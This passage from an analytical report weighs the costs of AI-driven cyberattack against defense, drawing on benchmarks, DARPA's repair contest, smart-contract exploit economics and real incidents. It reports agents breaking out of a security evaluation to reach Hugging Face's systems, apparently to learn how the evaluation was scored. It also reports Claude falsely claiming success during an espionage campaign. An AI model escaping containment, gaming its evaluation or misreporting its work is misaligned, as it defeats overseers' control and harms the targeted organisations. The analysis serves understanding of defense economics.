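| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 18.8 | 91.3% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 76.1% | 10.3 | 73.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that extra spending helps attackers more reliably, but it had little room to improve on the attack tasks, just as Opus had little room on the defense questions. DeepSeek gives the cleanest comparison because it started with similar scores on both. It gained ten points on attack and none on defense, and doubling its defense budget to $4.20 added only 0.9 points. This suggests the paper's conclusion is right, but the result comes from one model, and the defense questions are old and public. Three other models or versions, including GPT-5.5 and Opus, earned about half the points when given the questions without any evidence,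 so they had probably learned some of the answers in training.

For some models, safeguards affected the results more than money did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts, while refusals affected only five of its 93 attempts at defense. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack score rose from 9% to 87% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other conditions may also have changed between the two runs. An attacker with an ordinary account would have achieved little with either model, even with an equal budget.

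Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing attacking agents against active defenders, because undefended targets may soon be so easy that they no longer separate the best models. Such tests would be much more useful for judging parity if the results also included how many tokens each side used and whether ordinary users could still do their work.

### Automated repair in DARPA's contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA concluded in August 2025, tested defense without an attacker. Seven teams built systems that searched open-source software for planted flaws and repaired them without human help. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

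The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, whereas maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them through Project Glasswing. Glasswing began later and used stronger models, so better technology can't explain the contest's higher rate. The contest could accept a patch once it passed the organizers' checks, while a maintainer has to review the change, release it and deal with any problems it causes. The $152 should therefore be compared with the token cost of a repair, not with the $3,900 in the earlier Firefox example, most of which was human labor.

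An earlier benchmark, *BountyBench* (2025), also found that agents did well at repair when given a report of the flaw. It used 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its agents completed patching tasks worth $14,793.50 in rewards but discovery tasks worth only $5,825. Because the patching agents started with that report, the comparison is better evidence of how hard flaws are to find than of which side has the advantage.

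### Break-even points for smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Researchers can run an exploit on a copy of the blockchain and see how much it would have stolen, so smart contracts are unusually good for comparing an attack's costs with its gains.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a tool that lets a language model search a contract for flaws and test its exploits. They tried it with six models on 36 contracts that real attackers had robbed, and it reproduced attacks on 26 of them. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw of this kind, they estimate that an attacker breaks even when a successful exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender breaks even only when it is worth $60,000.

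The published inputs roughly reproduce both figures. The value at which a search pays for itself is

break-even value = cost per search / (share of contracts with a flaw × chance of success × share of the value the searcher keeps)

With the most expensive model, a search cost $3.59 on average, and the economic analysis assumes a 63% chance of success. An attacker who keeps all the money at risk therefore breaks even at 3.59 / (0.001 × 0.63), or about $5,700. An outside defender who earns a reward of 10% of that money breaks even at ten times as much, or about $57,000.

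On this reading, the tenfold gap comes from how the defender gets paid. If searches became ten times cheaper, the two figures would fall to about $570 and $5,700, but the gap would still be tenfold. A 50% reward would reduce it to a factor of two. The contract's owner, who stands to lose the full amount, has the same break-even point as the attacker. So the study gives a good reason to raise rewards, but it doesn't show that AI inherently favors attack.

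Timing may matter more than the price. In simulations based on past attacks, a defender who detected the flaw immediately had an 86% to 89% chance of success, compared with 6% to 21% after a week's delay. Those figures assume only defenders have the tool. Gervais and Zhou note that attackers who also had it would behave differently, so the real chances could be lower. Both researchers are affiliated with a blockchain company as well as universities.

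In a later test, an attacker would have only slightly more than broken even. Anthropic had agents search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws on a simulated blockchain. The agents found new flaws in two of them, or about 0.07%, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou assumed. The exploits were worth $3,694, and the search with GPT-5 cost $3,476. An attacker would have made $218, while a defender who received 10% of the exploits' value would have lost about $3,100.

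Two 2026 benchmarks give conflicting results on how well agents handle real incidents. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), from March, gave five agents six hours on each of 22 incidents. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit, though the best agent had succeeded on 61.1% of a set of selected tasks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from June, reported a best exploit score of 43.7%. Its top agent made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

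Newer models may explain part of the difference. The source of the cases may also contribute, because *CyberChainBench* takes them from a public archive of past attacks, and some of the solutions could have been in the models' training data. Its results therefore probably overstate how well agents would attack unfamiliar contracts. The best agents scored only 23.4% on patching, well below their score for exploits, whereas defenders in the 15-minute contests patched more often than attackers got in. How easy it is to repair software evidently depends on the software and on what counts as a successful patch.

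### Three attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second. The group broke into only a small number of its targets. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude sometimes falsely claimed success, so someone had to check its work. The campaign shows that AI can do most of the labor of an attack, but its low success rate gives little reason to think that speed alone overwhelms defenders.

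In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and got into Hugging Face's systems, with no human attacker directing them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack is alarming evidence of what many agents can do together, but weak evidence about the economics of crime, because the agents weren't paying for their tokens or trying to make money.

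The clearest case of a large criminal-style campaign involved PaperCut, a program organizations use to manage printing. Cosandal and colleagues cite a report that an attacker used hundreds of agents to exploit recently disclosed PaperCut vulnerabilities. The first break-in took less than four hours, and the campaign reached at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

The report doesn't give the cost. If 500 agents each used $168 in tokens, the median for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the bill would have been $84,000, or about $190 per system. The true figure could be many times higher or lower. Either way, defenders would have gained nothing by spending more on finding new flaws, because these flaws were already public. The outcome depended on how quickly each organization could patch its server or take it off the internet.

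The difference between 440 systems and a handful of organizations also has a lot to do with the choice of target. The espionage group wanted particular victims, while the PaperCut attacker could take any exposed system, so a few hours' delay by the slowest organizations was enough. Counting break-ins makes the PaperCut campaign look far more successful, but it doesn't measure what the attacker gained from each one.

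### Why attacks have not risen as fast as patches

These cases show what is possible but don't show how common it is. In September, Martin reported no rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching. The NCSC reported a marked rise by November, but the autumn still has no good public count. As of early December, attacks have probably increased, but nobody outside the agencies and companies that investigate them can tell by how much.

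The comparison with patches is also less informative than it sounds, because the number of patches rises when defenders search more, whatever attackers do. If attackers use only about 1% of newly cataloged vulnerabilities, as they did in 2025, a thousand extra patches might cover ten flaws that they would have used. Attacks could therefore stay level or rise slightly even if every patch were useful.

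Delay probably explains much of what Martin saw. The first open-weight model that Anthropic considered comparable to Claude Mythos Preview came out in August, so most criminals had only had a model that good for a few weeks. News of attacks also takes time to emerge. The Equifax break-in of May 2017 became public only that September. At that pace, some break-ins from August 2026 would only now be coming to light. The NCSC's change of tone between September and November fits this explanation, but two statements without numbers can't confirm it.

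Poor measurement could hide a large increase in attacks by AI agents. Suppose agents carried out 2% of all attacks in the spring and five times as many attacks in the autumn, while other attacks stayed the same. The total would rise by only 8%, which could pass for ordinary variation. Investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved. The evidence cited by Bengio and colleagues comes from AI companies, which can look for misuse of their own services but can't monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's computer.

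AI can also make an attack look like somebody else's work. In the enterprise runs of *Synthetic APTs*, between 55% and 80% of the techniques agents used matched the public profile of the group they were imitating. An investigator might therefore blame a known state group for an attack by one person with an agent. This would distort the record of who is attacking but not reduce the total number of attacks.

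Some attackers may not need more compute. During security tests in the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, and according to Martin, most got in by basic means such as exposed passwords. Attackers who can already do that gain little from a cheaper way to find new flaws. Criminals also need people they trust to negotiate ransoms and move money, and a larger token budget doesn't give them more of those people. The PaperCut campaign suggests that this need limits break-ins less than it limits making money from them.

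The most hopeful explanation, that defense is working, has the least direct support. Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited at companies with early access to Mythos Preview, though better attack tools could have hidden the effect of the patches. The military network shows that a well-prepared defender can hold out against a frontier model for hours.

Insurers and national agencies could distinguish between these explanations by comparing organizations that install patches within a week with those that take two months, before and after June 2026. If the patches are preventing attacks, break-ins through software flaws should have fallen in the fast group relative to the slow one. If attackers are relying on stolen passwords instead, the two groups should differ little. A rise only in the slow group would mean that attackers are using the new flaws and that faster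 installation is keeping them out.
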